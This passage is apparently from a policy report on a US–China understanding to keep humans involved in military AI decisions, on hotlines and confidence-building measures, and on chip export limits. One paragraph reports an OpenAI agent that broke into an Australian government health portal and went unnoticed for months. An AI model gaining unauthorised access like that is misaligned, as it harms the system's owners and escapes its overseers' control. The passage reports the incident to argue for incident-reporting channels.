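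The main result was a spoken understanding. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person being involved. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. When NBC asked what a minimal set of guardrails meant,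 Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

The definition of human involvement matters because a person can be involved in very different ways. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who approves a thousand machine-chosen targets in one morning is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, which would probably require inspecting military command systems.

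The understanding may still offer some assurance. Lonergan argued that automating retaliation makes a threat more believable but makes it less safe for the rival to hold back. A promise to keep people involved makes restraint safer for the rival but the threat less believable. Neither side has said that it wants machines to start wars, so each gives up little by making the promise and reveals little about what else it would concede.

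### Confidence-building measures

An article in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it limits nothing and has no means of verification or enforcement. The article instead judges the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate or see what the other is doing. Such measures are easier to agree on when great powers have little appetite for new limits, because neither side has to give up an advantage. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

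The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings with the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous incidents at sea. In 1987 the two governments set up centres to exchange information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended their work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

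The earlier calculation about surprise attack shows how a hotline might help. The frightened neighbour strikes if it is more than 43 per cent sure that the defender is about to attack. Suppose a strange event leaves it 50 per cent sure. A defender not planning an attack would call to explain 90 per cent of the time, and one planning an attack would call 60 per cent of the time to buy a few hours. After a call, the neighbour's estimate falls to 40 per cent and it waits. If the defender doesn't call, the estimate rises to 80 per cent and the neighbour strikes. A channel that one side fails to use can make a crisis worse. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary.

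AI may produce more of these strange events. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, relays a CNN story about American forces preparing to board a merchant ship because they believed it carried nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence at the last moment and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The same report describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI did not notice until August and told Australia only on 10 September. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American attack, and nobody in Washington could have corrected them for months.

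Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. An AI agent that gained unauthorized access to systems in the other country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now leads the Asia Society, said in a Chinese broadcast that he understood the channel was already running.

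Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, a year after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks also warns that talks can become an end in themselves. But a state that has agreed with its rival on what counts as normal behaviour may notice sooner when the rival's behaviour changes. Domestic reporting rules could also give inspectors a starting point if the two sides later agreed on limits.

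### The case for keeping a lead

The American government wants to manage the risks of AI without giving up its lead. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says hackers already use in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent abroad.

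A lead can also help an agreement hold when China doubts American resolve. If China thought a response to cheating was only 80 per cent likely, the window in Gan's example would have to be at least 9.1 months instead of 6.9, and a larger lead is one way to get the extra time. But the lead must not make the agreement much less attractive to China. If China also expected the United States to end up with 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the window would have to be just over 12 months. The agreement could then start only if the lead also lengthened the time China needed to catch up.

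China may see little reason to accept limits while it is behind. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A state in that position would probably resist a freeze and might prefer equal ceilings high enough to leave it room to grow. In its official statements on the summits, China mentions shared risks and human control but does not say what limits, if any, it would accept.

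Chip restrictions may slow China's research and so give the United States more time to respond to a breakout. They also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. American officials can trace chips that American companies sell but would know much less about chips from Chinese factories, so a later agreement might need more intrusive inspections to find them.
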